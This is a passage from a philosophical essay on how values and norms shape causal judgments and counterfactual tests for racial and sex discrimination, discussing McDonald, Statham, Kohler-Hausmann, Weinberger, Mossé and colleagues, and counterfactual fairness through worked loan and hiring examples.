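The difference remained when the outcome was good and when the "violator" was a wire. The 327 participants who taught philosophy or had doctorates in it gave the same pattern of answers. But the doctor's average of 3.9 is just below the middle of the scale, so participants as a group did not quite agree that the doctor's decision caused the recovery, though they rejected this claim less firmly than the one about the pharmacist.

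Later experiments suggest that blame matters after all. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, discuss a story in which a cat startles a pedestrian, who steps into the path of a rollerblader called Mark. Most participants named the cat as the cause of the collision. When the story added a rule against rollerblading on the footpath, most named Mark. In five preregistered experiments with 2,688 participants, Güver and Kneer found that people judged someone to be more of a cause even for breaking a silly rule, or a sensible one with no bearing on the harm. A silly rule would be, for example, a ban on rollerblading in a grey shirt. If Mark had obeyed it by wearing a blue shirt, he would still have hit the pedestrian, so people who considered that alternative should not have judged him more of a cause for breaking the rule.

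Güver and Kneer attribute the effect to a bias driven by blame. They also use this finding against Sytsma's rival view, defended in *The Responsibility Account* (2021), that causal statements properly express judgments of responsibility. That bias can hardly explain the result for the wires, since nobody blames a wire. But given the findings about silly rules, we can't infer that a norm ought to influence people's judgments just because it does. The sorting test has the same limitation, since two people may agree on every fact and still differ because one of them is biased. Anyone who appeals to a value should therefore also be able to explain why it is relevant to the case.

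### Does causation itself depend on norms?

Some philosophers conclude that norms help determine what causes what, not only what people say about it. McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, replies that the experiments do not support this. On McDonald's view, one thing causes another relative to a background of possibilities, meaning the ways the situation could have been different. Norms influence which background we have in mind, but whether the causal relation holds against that background does not depend on us.

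To see how this works, suppose that two pens were on the desk that Monday and that the receptionist later needed one.

| Does Professor Smith take a pen? | Does the assistant take a pen? | Pens left | Can the receptionist write the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes (actual) | yes (actual) | 0 | no |
| yes | no | 1 | yes |
| no | yes | 1 | yes |
| no | no | 2 | yes |

Whether it mattered that the assistant took a pen depends on what we assume about Smith. If we hold fixed what Smith actually did, we compare the first two rows, and it did matter. If we suppose instead that Smith followed the rule, we compare the last two rows, and it made no difference. So the norm can do more than direct our attention to Smith. It can also change what we assume about him, and therefore the answer to a question about the assistant. But both comparisons are correct, and nobody's opinion of the rule affects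 how many pens are left in any row.

McDonald's other argument concerns how children learn about causes. In experiments that began with Albert Michotte, one shape on a screen moves up to another and stops, and the second shape moves off. Viewers see the first shape launch the second unless the gap or delay is too large. Viewers can pick up these cues from a single event, but to apply a norm they have to classify the event as one of a type. McDonald proposes that our earliest concept of one event causing another is free of norms, and that the adult concept still refers to the same relation.

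The first argument is convincing as a reply to the experiments. Participants would rate Smith above the assistant whether norms are part of causation or only affect which background people select, so we cannot tell from the ratings which is true. The argument about children is more speculative. Seeing one shape launch another is weak evidence of what adults mean when they say that a gardener's neglect killed some plants, because neglect involves no contact or movement to see.

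Fearnley (2023), in *What Would Have Been and What Should Have Been*, reaches the opposite conclusion to McDonald's, that causal facts partly depend on moral facts. Fearnley argues that theories of causation meet the usual requirements better if they take moral considerations into account. The disagreement should matter to philosophers, but it makes little difference to the work of judging a particular case. Even if McDonald is right, the homeowner and the gardener still have to choose a background before they can say whose failure killed the plants.

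### Can wind and solar power replace fossil fuels?

In the stories about pens and wires, participants know how the parts of the situation depend on one another. Statham (2018), in *Normative commitments, causal structure, and policy disagreement*, argues that values can also affect how people understand that structure, by influencing which variables they hold fixed in the background and which they treat as open to change.

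Statham examines the dispute over whether renewable energy, mainly wind and solar power, can replace fossil fuels, using arguments from the website ProCon.org. The site listed 19 arguments that alternative energy can do so and 18 against, plus seven on each side about government subsidies. Statham takes the replacement question, which sounds purely factual, to ask whether some practically realistic intervention would bring the change about. People who disagree about what governments should do will consider different interventions.

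Some invented prices show how this can change an answer. Suppose a unit of electricity from fossil fuels costs 8 cents to produce, of which the government pays 2 as a subsidy. Producing it also does 3 cents' worth of damage to health and the environment, for which the producer pays nothing. A unit of wind power costs 9 cents, gets no subsidy and does no such damage. If a town had bought whichever was cheaper, would it have bought wind power?

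| What we hold fixed | Price of fossil power | Price of wind power | What the town would have bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| the subsidy and the free use of health and environment | 6 cents | 9 cents | fossil power |
| only the free use of health and environment | 8 cents | 9 cents | fossil power |
| neither | 11 cents | 9 cents | wind power |

Two people can agree on every figure and still give different answers. One thinks that producers should pay for the damage they do, so she includes a charge for it among the things that could change, while the other thinks that governments should leave such matters alone. Statham observes that someone who believes nobody should intervene on a variable treats its present value as the only serious possibility, and so has no reason to include other values in a causal model.

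The facts still limit what we can sensibly hold fixed. Rain causes floods by raising rivers, so anyone who held the level of the river fixed would wrongly conclude that rain makes no difference to flooding. Statham therefore excludes variables on a causal path between the ones under study from those that we should hold fixed. (Which paths a fairness test should permit is a further question.)

Statham doubts that a larger model, with every variable anyone wants to change, would end the dispute. The model would still need a figure in cents for damage to health and the environment, and there is probably no neutral way to set one. People who agree that a switch would eliminate jobs and clean the air can also disagree about how much each effect matters to a country's standard of living. In extreme cases, some people want a different kind of economy, built around conserving resources, and a model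 of the present economy may not predict what would happen in theirs.

Perhaps both sides have the same causal structure in mind and each emphasises the parts that help it. Statham accepts that this may explain some of the difference, but finds it implausible as a full explanation. The evidence is not decisive, because the published arguments come from a debate where people also disagree about the facts, so we can't tell from them what people would hold fixed if they agreed on the facts. The case establishes that values can affect the choice of a model, but not how often they do.

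### Is the choice merely pragmatic?

A critic may reply that choosing what to hold fixed is like choosing the scale of a map, where some scales serve a purpose better than others but using one expresses no values. The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* takes a related position on how finely to divide causal variables, judging ways of reasoning by how well they help people achieve their goals.

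This is often right. An electrician who moves the red wire back to its proper place expresses no moral opinion about it. A stated purpose can also shift people's judgments. Kaiserman reports an experiment by Clarke and colleagues about two cars that collide at an intersection after one driver runs a red light and the other goes through a green one. Participants tended to say that only the driver who ran the red light caused the collision. They were much more likely to count both drivers as causes when instructed to consider "the physics of the situation".

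But a purpose can involve a value judgment. If the purpose is to find out whether a bank discriminated against Nora, and "discriminated" implies that it wronged her, we have to decide what would count as a wrong before we know what to hold fixed. People affected by a decision may also have different purposes, and deciding whose purpose to serve is not a technical matter. So we can extend the sorting test by asking whether two people who agreed on the facts and the purpose would still choose differently. If not, the remaining choice is pragmatic in the critic's sense, though we may still need to defend the purpose.

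Nora's application involves at least four judgments that someone might call pragmatic, and values enter each of them in a different way.

We first have to choose a question, and which one is worth asking depends on values. The bank may care only about equal treatment at equal incomes, while a regulator might ask whether the system passes on disadvantages that began elsewhere. Once we have chosen the bank's question, we need no further moral judgment to hold Nora's income at $40,000.

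An investigator may also propose to hold normal conditions fixed. "Normal" can mean common or acceptable, and Hitchcock and Knobe think that people tend to merge the two. An income of $40,000 might be common among Latina women in Nora's city and still result from treatment that nobody should accept. We can use wage statistics to answer the factual question of whether that income is common, but not to decide whether it is acceptable.

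How much weight to give each respect of similarity depends heavily on what the comparison is for. If we want to predict whether Nora will repay the loan, we can use records of past borrowers to work out how much weight to give her income and years of schooling. Those records can't give us the weights for deciding which other applicants can fairly be compared with her, because then we aren't trying to measure repayment.

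Finally, someone has to decide which errors are tolerable. Suppose the evidence suggests a 40% probability that obstacles at school and work cost Nora at least $20,000 a year, enough to keep her below the system's threshold of $60,000. An investigator who lets her income rise to $60,000 has a 60% chance of finding a difference that was not there, and one who holds it at $40,000 has a 40% chance of missing a real one. If the two errors are equally bad, holding her income fixed does less expected harm. But if missing a real difference is twice as bad, the expected harm of holding her income fixed is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for letting it rise. Two investigators who accept the same probability can therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about how bad each error is.

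### Does this make counterfactuals less objective?

The usual view is that a counterfactual is more than an opinion even when values help determine what we hold fixed, because it is true or false once we have stated that choice. Kaiserman compares causal claims with the word "tall". Whether Kim is tall depends on whether we mean tall for a basketball player or tall for a person, but once we say which, we can find out by measuring. Similarly, someone who thinks it unfair to hold Nora's income fixed can still check what the system would have decided with it fixed.

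The reply shows that we can't give whatever answer we like just because we have stated our choice. It is less successful at removing values from the facts that go into the answer. People can say they are counting damage to health and still disagree about how to price an illness. LPE Project's *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference* finds a similar mixture of theoretical, empirical and normative reasoning in attempts to calculate the "effects of race" in criminal justice.

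The reply also doesn't settle which choice to act on when a decision requires one. In *McKew v Holland*, a case that Kaiserman discusses, an employer's negligence had left a man with a leg that sometimes gave way. Three weeks later he fell on a steep staircase without a handrail and was injured again. The House of Lords held that the negligence did not cause the second injury, even though he would not have suffered it without the negligence. Lord Reid reasoned that if an injured man acts unreasonably, what follows is the result of his own conduct.

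Some legal scholars, including Richard Wright and Jane Stapleton, want judges to separate two questions in such cases. A judge would first decide, as a purely factual matter, whether the injury would have happened without the negligence, and then how far the employer's liability should extend. Stapleton worries that judges who treat both as questions of causation will not justify their value judgments properly. Kaiserman thinks this worry is somewhat overstated, since judges usually know when a causal claim depends on a normative question. Kaiserman also sees nothing wrong with letting reasonableness affect what counts as a cause.

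Even if Kaiserman is right about the meaning of "cause", separating the questions helps the person who loses the case. A man who learns only that negligence did not cause his fall can't tell whether to challenge the evidence about his leg or the judge's opinion of how carefully he should have used the stairs.

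## Deciding what changes when race or sex is changed

Anyone running a fairness test first has to decide what an antecedent such as "had Nora not been Latina" changes. How people understand that antecedent depends partly on what they think race is.

### What "another race" would mean

Some philosophers think races are biological groups. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) cites Quayshawn Spencer's view that races are possibly overlapping genetic clusters of people that population geneticists have good reason to study. On such a view, "had she been of another race" supposes that Nora's genes were different. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi imagined an experiment that changes the genes of a fetus and with them the race of the future child. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*,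 replies that even if such a change made sense, it would be the wrong one for most complaints. A candidate who was turned down for a job last week is not asking whether she would have got it after living her whole life as a member of another race, and after such a life she would probably never have applied.

Other philosophers deny that races exist. If they are right, the antecedent, taken literally, gives Nora a property that nobody has. If nobody could have that property, the antecedent is impossible. On both Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, it is then trivially true that the bank would have approved her and also that it would have refused her.

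But people who think races are unreal can still study what happens when others believe in them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, imagine an anthropologist who visits a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a small stick. In one version the woman has a pointy hat and a warty nose, and in the other she has neither. The anthropologist records who screams. She doesn't need to believe in witches to learn how people react to someone they think is one. Similarly, a tester who thinks races are unreal can ask what the bank would have done if it had believed something else about Nora's race.

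Most academics who write on the subject now think that race is socially constructed. According to Kohler-Hausmann's (2019) summary of this view in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law, rather than nature, created the racial categories that Americans use. Over hundreds of years, they made skin colour and ancestry matter in a way that freckles do not.

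People who accept this history can still disagree about what makes a particular person a member of a race. "Thin" constructionists think only appearance and ancestry determine membership, while "thick" constructionists add social facts. Mossé and colleagues give several examples of the thick view, including Taylor, who counts housing, employment and insurance conditions, and Mills, whose seven criteria include culture, experience and how people identify themselves.

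For a thin constructionist, "had Nora not been Latina" changes her looks and her ancestors, and whether her income would have changed as a result is a separate question. For a thick constructionist, her job and neighbourhood may partly constitute her being Latina rather than result from it. If so, a tester could not change her ethnicity without changing at least one of them, just as nobody can repaint a red door blue without changing its shade.

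One worry about the thick view is that it seems to imply that people can change race by moving house. Mossé and colleagues reply that a feature can be part of what race consists in without being enough by itself to change anyone's race.

The same choice arises for sex. The philosopher Sally Haslanger defines a woman as someone whom society systematically subordinates and marks out for this treatment by bodily features, real or imagined, that people take as evidence of a female role in reproduction. Someone who accepts this definition and asks what would have happened "had she been a man" has to suppose that the subordination was absent too, while someone who defines sex by chromosomes doesn't have to.

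### Discrimination as a thick concept

People who test for discrimination usually compare how someone was treated with how the same person would have been treated had only their race been different. Kohler-Hausmann argues that no such causal comparison can identify discrimination without a moral theory, because of the kind of concept discrimination is.

The philosopher Bernard Williams called a concept "thick" if it describes and evaluates at the same time, as cowardice and brutality do. A thin concept such as "bad" evaluates an action but barely describes it. To apply a thick concept, we need to know a good deal about the society in question. Someone who knew nothing of its manners, for example, could not tell which acts were chivalrous.

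Kohler-Hausmann classes discrimination as a thick concept and defines it as acting on, or reproducing, some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. To recognise discrimination, we need an account of what constitutes the category and a view of what is fair given that account.

The article's title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy makes himself up as a white man and goes about New York. A shop gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. Without the make-up, he would have had to pay for the newspaper. Now suppose a shopkeeper gave free newspapers to everyone without freckles. A freckled customer would have got one if she had no freckles, but we would call the shopkeeper odd. The two counterfactuals have the same form, so to explain why only the first is racial discrimination, we have to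 say what being white or Black means in the United States and why it is wrong to act on that.

People can also disagree about whether a contrast is wrong even when it holds. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the plaintiffs' expert calculated that certain Asian American applicants with a 25% chance of admission would have had more than a 36% chance if Harvard had treated them as white, and more than 95% if it had treated them as African American. Kohler-Hausmann observes that someone who accepts such figures still has to decide whether they amount to a discriminatory wrong.

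Weinberger does not dispute that we need moral and social knowledge to decide which categories to protect. But once we have decided, he sees no reason why a causal contrast can't help detect discrimination. A person's claim to have suffered racial discrimination would be much weaker if they would have been treated the same whatever their race.

Kohler-Hausmann's examples show that a causal contrast is not sufficient for discrimination, but it could still be necessary, which is all its defenders need to claim. Mossé and colleagues, for instance, say that someone suffers direct racial discrimination *only if* her race caused her to be treated worse. To defeat that claim, a critic has to show that the contrast makes no sense because nobody can suppose that a person's race is different and everything else about them is the same.

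### The modularity objection

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make that case with a well-known dispute about graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place.

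Pearl's model of the case has three variables: sex (S), choice of department (D) and admission (A). Two equations connect them:

D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

The first gives the department an applicant chooses, depending on sex. The second gives the admission decision, depending on sex and department. We can intervene on D so that everyone applies to the mathematics department, and then use the second equation exactly as before to compare men with women. This relies on modularity, the assumption that one variable in a causal model can be changed without directly changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection runs as follows:

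1. A model with separate variables for sex and choice of department assumes modularity.
2. That assumption makes sense only if sex and the pattern of department choices are distinct things, so that sex would still be what it is if the pattern disappeared.
3. Sex, as a social status, partly consists in such patterns. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society is that people regard mathematics as a male subject.
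4. Changing the pattern therefore changes what sex is, and we have no reason to expect the second equation to stay the same.
5. So a calculation that changes one and keeps the other does not isolate an effect of sex.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the third step with an analogy to religion. Suppose a model includes separate variables for being Catholic, attending Sunday Mass and believing that the pope is infallible. If these variables are modular, we could suppose that all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays, while "Catholic" kept its present meaning and all its other effects. That is absurd, because Mass is part of what Catholicism is. They compare this change to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule and then asking about the properties of water, even though what remains is a hydroxide ion.

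The objection is that we don't know what we are supposing when we suppose that someone's race or sex is changed. Pearl's answer to earlier doubts about modularity, that we can suppose a change even if nobody could carry it out, doesn't address this objection.

The objection depends on the third step, which a thin constructionist would reject. It also shifts between claims about individuals and claims about society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individual Catholics differ, and give the example of Clara, who rejects the pope and has not been to Mass since she was six. We can easily imagine telling an employer about her. They reply that facts about Clara matter only as evidence of how Catholicism affects people in general, and that in general the pope's authority and Catholicism are not separate.

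That reply is convincing when someone uses the Berkeley model to predict admissions in a society where women and men choose the same subjects. It is less convincing when a tester changes a single application, because that doesn't change the social meaning of sex. Even then, the tester has to say which part of the application stands for sex.

### Varying a perception, a component or a signal

Three proposals avoid changing race itself. In 2011 the legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed varying the decision-maker's perception of race instead. Kohler-Hausmann explains that two difficulties led to this proposal. Nobody can change an applicant's race on the day she applies, and nearly everything else about her took shape after birth and may be partly a result of her race. In a loan decision, the supposed change happens when the officer first perceives the applicant's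 race, and everything that was true of the applicant before then, including Nora's income, stays fixed. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". Choosing that moment therefore settles the moral question of what a lender is responsible for.

Weinberger thinks this gets something right, since a rejected applicant usually wants to know what would have happened if the employer had thought she was of another race. But he doesn't think a test should depend on who first noticed her race and when. If a committee of five rejects her, we don't need to know which member noticed first. We also can't replace "race" with "perception of race" throughout a model, because race may have affected her qualifications years earlier, independently of this employer's perception.

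A harder case is an employer who rejects a white applicant because he wrongly believes the applicant is Black. Under Greiner and Rubin's proposal, this case has the same structure as any other. Weinberger suggests that it might not be racial discrimination, though he admits that this is controversial. The legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes argue that people can suffer racial discrimination whatever their actual race, because the wrong is in responding to harmful social meanings. They seem to be right at least about the employer, who follows the same rule whether or not he guesses the applicant's race correctly.

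In 2016 the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of components such as name, neighbourhood and dialect. A tester can change one component even though nobody can change the whole bundle. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the metaphor suggests the other components would keep their effects when one is changed, which may not be true if those effects depend on how the components fit together.

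Weinberger instead objects that the proposal doesn't explain why testers choose the components they do. When the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés under different names, they left out Maurice and Jerome. These names are disproportionately African American, but people they surveyed did not recognise them as such. If a name mattered only as a component of race, Maurice should have worked as well as any other. The experimenters couldn't use it because employers would not have learned the applicant's race from it.

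Weinberger therefore proposes varying a signal of race. Let C be the category, S a signal that reliably tracks it, and Y the decision. To find the effect of C on Y, we change S from its actual value to the value it would have had if C had been different. The applicant's race stays the same, but the employer receives the signal that an applicant of another race would have sent.

He compares this to asking whether a painting sold for a high price because it was authentic. We can't turn a forgery into an original, but we can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. We learn about the effect of authenticity this way, even though authenticity is more than a catalogue listing. Sometimes a tester can block a signal instead of changing it. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark.

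The proposal works best when there are few signals and the tester controls them all. Weinberger illustrates its limits with a play in which actors of the opposite sex re-enacted a 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many people in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than the original and asked why he smiled so much. This doesn't show that Clinton's sex had not counted against her, because audiences interpret a man's smile and a woman's smile differently, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. Once we start adjusting behavior that people interpret differently in men and women, it is hard to say where to stop. Weinberger accepts that when the list of signals is endless, there may be no clear causal answer to what effect a candidate's sex had.

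Mossé and colleagues criticize him on a different point. To avoid the modularity objection, he has to classify every feature that might be part of race, including a person's university and social position, as a mere signal of race. Only appearance and ancestry then count as race itself, so he has in effect adopted the thin view that his opponents reject.

We can apply the proposals to Nora, whose income is $40,000, again assuming that the system checks only whether income reaches $60,000.

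| What the tester varies | What changes | The system's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Perception of race | nothing, since the system has no such perception | refuses |
| Surname, as a component | her surname | refuses |
| Income, as a component | her income, to $60,000 | approves |
| Signals, not counting income | her surname, address and similar cues | refuses |

The last row depends on leaving income out of the signals, although income carries some information about ethnicity. Weinberger recognises this problem with job qualifications. He leaves them out because he makes the moral assumption that an employer who considers them does not thereby discriminate.

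### What a decision-maker perceives

The proposal to vary perceptions assumes that we know what a perception of race contains. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that most researchers have never said. Their main example is a study of prosecutors who decide whether to charge people after an arrest. Researchers usually define the effect of perceived race as the average of

Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)

where Y is 1 if the prosecutor files charges and 0 if not. The letters b and w stand for perceiving the person as Black or as white, and x stands for everything else in the file, such as the number of previous arrests. Both terms contain the same x, so the formula treats the rest of the file as meaning the same thing in each case.

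Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite experiments that suggest that it does not. People who see a name they associate with Black Americans also form beliefs about the person's class and criminal record. In one study, people were more likely to see a push as violent when they thought the person pushing was Black. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would therefore replace x with bx in the first term and wx in the second, to show that the prosecutor reads the file as the record of a Black or a white person. Ursula's witnesses are a simpler example. Those who see the hat and the warts see a witch casting a spell, while the others see a woman talking to herself and moving a branch.

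This matters when researchers "control" for a feature, meaning that they compare only cases that are alike in that feature. Suppose prosecutors charge 60% of the people they perceive as Black and 50% of otherwise similar people they perceive as white, and seven points of that ten-point gap come from a belief that the Black arrestees are poorer. A researcher who controls for that belief will report a gap of three points. But if the belief is part of perceiving someone as Black, the effect of perceiving race is the full ten points, and the researcher has removed most of it.

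A researcher may have a good reason to report the smaller figure, such as thinking that prosecutors may legitimately take poverty into account, so that only people whom prosecutors believe to be equally poor have a claim to equal treatment. That is a moral view about whom prosecutors should treat alike. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't object to researchers relying on such views, but they do object to presenting them as statistical technique.

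Giving two people identical files can make them seem less alike to a prosecutor. If both files give the place of arrest as Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn, the prosecutor may not be surprised that the Black arrestee was there but may wonder what the white one was doing. Or suppose the police stop Black men so often that a typical Black man of a certain age has two previous arrests, while a typical white man of that age has none. If each file shows one previous arrest, that is fewer than we would expect for the Black man and more than we would expect for the white man.

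In a 2022 study, Johann Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their files were similar. They concluded that perceived race had limited effects on charging there. Another study found that prosecutors charged white people arrested for minor offences more often than Black people with comparable files. On the usual definition, that would be evidence of discrimination against white people. Someone who thinks that prosecutors may take discriminatory policing into account when they read an arrest record need not accept either conclusion.

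The experiments are good evidence that beliefs about class and crime accompany the perception of race. They are weaker evidence that these beliefs are part of the perception, because perceiving someone as Black might instead lead, a moment later, to the belief that he is poor. A tester does not have to settle this before designing a test, because either way someone has to decide whether the beliefs' influence counts as discrimination.

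### Causal abstraction and the bird that pecks at red things

Mossé and colleagues accept the thick view of race for the sake of argument and still defend causal models. They think both sides in the dispute over modularity have assumed that race and the lower-level features it consists in must appear in the same model. They instead use two models, one for race and one for those features.

Mossé and colleagues give the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because the object was red. A single model with separate variables for "crimson" and "red" would not be modular, since nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade. But we can build one model with shades and another with only the colours red and blue, and connect them with a mapping, which they call an alignment.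 It takes crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

We can invent an alignment between any two models, so Mossé and colleagues add a requirement called causal consistency. To check it, we compare two routes to an answer:

- Change the shade in the detailed model, say from crimson to cyan, see what the bird does, and translate the result into the simpler model.
- Translate the change first, so that it becomes a change from red to blue, and see what the bird does in the simpler model.

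If both routes always give the same result, the simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one, and we can treat colour as a cause of pecking. This requirement can fail, as it does for a second bird trained to peck only at scarlet.

| Shade | Colour | First bird | Second bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson | red | pecks | does not peck |
| Scarlet | red | pecks | pecks |
| Cyan | blue | does not peck | does not peck |
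| Turquoise | blue | does not peck | does not peck |

Which red we replace with which blue makes no difference for the first bird, but it does for the second. The question "what would it have done had the object been red?" therefore has no single answer for the second bird, and the simpler model leaves out something that matters.

The detailed model for race contains features such as appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and work history, and the alignment assigns a race to each combination of them. To suppose that someone's race was different is to suppose that enough of these features were different for the alignment to assign another race. Names and race never appear in the same model, so each model can be modular. A change of name may still go with a change of race, but this is no more of a problem than a change of shade going with a change of colour.

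People can't be expected to be perfectly consistent, so Mossé and colleagues also allow approximate consistency. Roughly, this means that the effect of changing almost any one feature should be close to the average effect across the features. For example, a tester could change one racially associated feature of a job application at a time, record how far the chance of an interview falls, and check whether almost all of the drops are close to the average.

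| Feature changed | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 5 points | 1 point |
| University | 6 points | 12 points |
| Neighbourhood | 4 points | 2 points |
| Average | 5 points | 5 points |

Saying that race lowers an applicant's chance by five points is reasonably accurate for employer A, but it describes every row poorly for employer B. A tester who still wants a single figure for employer B has to decide how much weight to give each feature, which is the same problem as deciding how many articles are worth a book.

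Abstraction convincingly answers the formal objection, since it shows how race could be a cause even if it consists partly in names and schools. Whether race is a cause in this sense depends on whether a consistent alignment exists, which Mossé and colleagues treat as largely an empirical question. They think it is unclear whether any alignment would stay even approximately consistent across contexts. A tester can therefore be more confident in a claim about the effect of race on one bank's decisions than in a claim about the effect of race in general.

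They also concede that the framework still requires moral judgments. Someone has to decide which features belong to race, how much inconsistency to tolerate and which people to compare. If a Black applicant's résumé matches a white applicant's in everything but the name, it may describe very few real people. A tester might still choose that comparison because they think Black graduates of mostly white schools deserve the same opportunities as their white classmates, but they would have to defend that view. Even if the employer treated this pair equally, the tester could not conclude that it treats all other applicants equally. The framework's advantage is that it makes these assumptions explicit, so other people can challenge them one at a time.

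One consequence is especially useful. In a single model, a tester who holds a feature fixed while varying race or sex has to treat that feature as separate from it. With two models, this is no longer necessary. Suppose a man and a woman attend job interviews in identical skirts. A tester can agree that norms of dress are part of gender and still keep the skirts the same, because the aim is to find out whether employers treat men who break those norms as well as women who follow them. In Mossé and colleagues' framework, whatever a tester varies as a way of varying gender must be part of gender, but what the tester holds fixed may be part of it too. (The *Bostock* case, about a man whose employer fired him for being gay, turned partly on whether to vary sexual orientation along with sex.)

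Mossé and colleagues also distinguish two questions that the phrase "because of her race" can raise. They borrow the example of Oona, who isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether she would have been allowed to watch it if she had been an adult, or if she had still been a child but the rules for children had been different.

For Nora, the corresponding questions are whether the bank would have approved her had she been white, and whether it would have approved her had she not faced obstacles at school and at work because she is Latina. If she would have earned $60,000 without those obstacles, the answer to the second question is yes. A thick constructionist who wants to know how the obstacles affected her may find the second question better, because it can be answered while still imagining Nora as Latina.

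### What remains in dispute, and what to write down

These writers agree that a test for discrimination needs some moral judgment, but they disagree about the role that leaves for causal reasoning. Kohler-Hausmann thinks that calling a decision discriminatory means explaining it by what the social category consists in. On this view, a name-swapping experiment gives evidence of discrimination because most people already believe that applicants with the same qualifications deserve the same treatment, not because it isolates an effect of race. Mossé and colleagues reply that such explanations are also causal, because they imply what would have happened had the category been different. Weinberger warns that the law needs causal contrasts, because courts have to distinguish an employer who rejects someone for her race from one who simply dislikes her.

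They also disagree about whether a name is part of someone's race or only a sign of it. This makes little difference to a test that uses written applications, because the tester changes the name either way. It matters more for a feature like Nora's income. If income is part of what it is to be Latina, a tester who holds it fixed leaves part of Nora's ethnicity unchanged and owes her a reason for doing so.

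After this step, a tester should write down:

- **The alternative.** "White" or "Black", for example, and not just "not Latina". If several alternatives are relevant, each needs its own test.
- **What varies.** This could be Nora herself, the lender's perception of her, one component of her ethnicity, a set of signals, or the social norms attached to being Latina.
- **How each feature relates to the category.** The tester should list the features that might matter, such as surname, address, schooling and income, and classify each as part of being Latina, a signal of it or neither.
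- **What the decision-maker infers.** If the test changes a surname, the record should include any evidence of what loan officers conclude from it, including conclusions about class.
- **Reasons for holding features fixed.** Any feature that is part of the category or a signal of it, but stays the same in the test, needs a moral reason.

The entry for Nora's income might read: "We count low income as part of the disadvantage of being Latina in this city. We hold it at $40,000 because we are testing whether the bank treats people with equal incomes equally." Someone who thinks the bank should be responsible for more than equal treatment at equal incomes can accept the first sentence and challenge the second.

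## Deciding which effects of the change to let through

In Nora's case, the tester only had to decide whether her income should change along with her ethnicity. Most real decisions depend on several facts like income, and the tester has to make the same choice for each one.

### One applicant, four scores

Suppose an employer scores job applicants on their experience and, less defensibly, on their neighbourhood. A is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, N is a rating of the neighbourhood, and E is years of experience.

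N = 60 − 20A + u

E = 6 − 2A + v

Score = 40 + 5E + 0.2N

The background factors u and v stand for everything else that affects where people live and how long they have worked. Belonging to the group lowers an applicant's neighbourhood rating by 20 points and their experience by two years. The scoring formula doesn't include group membership, but membership still affects the score through N and E. N and E are mediators, variables through which one variable affects another. The pass mark is 75.

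Ruth belongs to the group, lives in a neighbourhood rated 50 and has four years of experience. She scores 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 and fails. We follow the same three steps as for Ana's exam to find what she would have scored outside the group. The first two equations give u = 10 and v = 0. We then set A to 0 and let everything that depends on it change, which raises N to 70 and E to 6.

| What we let change with her group | N | E | Score | Result |
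|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 50 | 4 | 70 | fail |
| Neighbourhood | 70 | 4 | 74 | fail |
| Experience | 50 | 6 | 80 | pass |
| Both | 70 | 6 | 84 | pass |

Only the decision about experience changes the verdict on Ruth. The decision about neighbourhood would change the verdict on another member of her group who scored 72, because four more points would be enough to pass. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) discusses borderline cases like Ruth's second row, where the decision-maker would reject both the actual person and her counterfactual version, although the counterfactual version comes closer to passing. A tester who records only passes and failures will miss the four-point difference, so it is better to compare scores as well.

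### Counterfactual fairness

One well-known test lets both mediators respond. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different, under a stated causal model. They write this as:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

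Ŷ is the prediction, A the protected attribute, X the person's other recorded features and U the background factors. The arrow stands for an intervention on A. The equation has to hold for every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′. The terms after the vertical bar describe the actual person, so both sides use background factors inferred from her actual record. Ruth's score would rise from 70 to 84 if we changed her group, so the employer's formula is not counterfactually fair.

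A prediction meets the definition if it uses only things that the protected attribute does not affect. The attribute affects N and E but not u and v. The employer could therefore use 82 + 5v + 0.2u, which is what each applicant would score outside the group. Ruth gets 84 on this formula whichever group she belongs to. The employer could calculate it by adding 14 points to the original score of everyone in Ruth's group.

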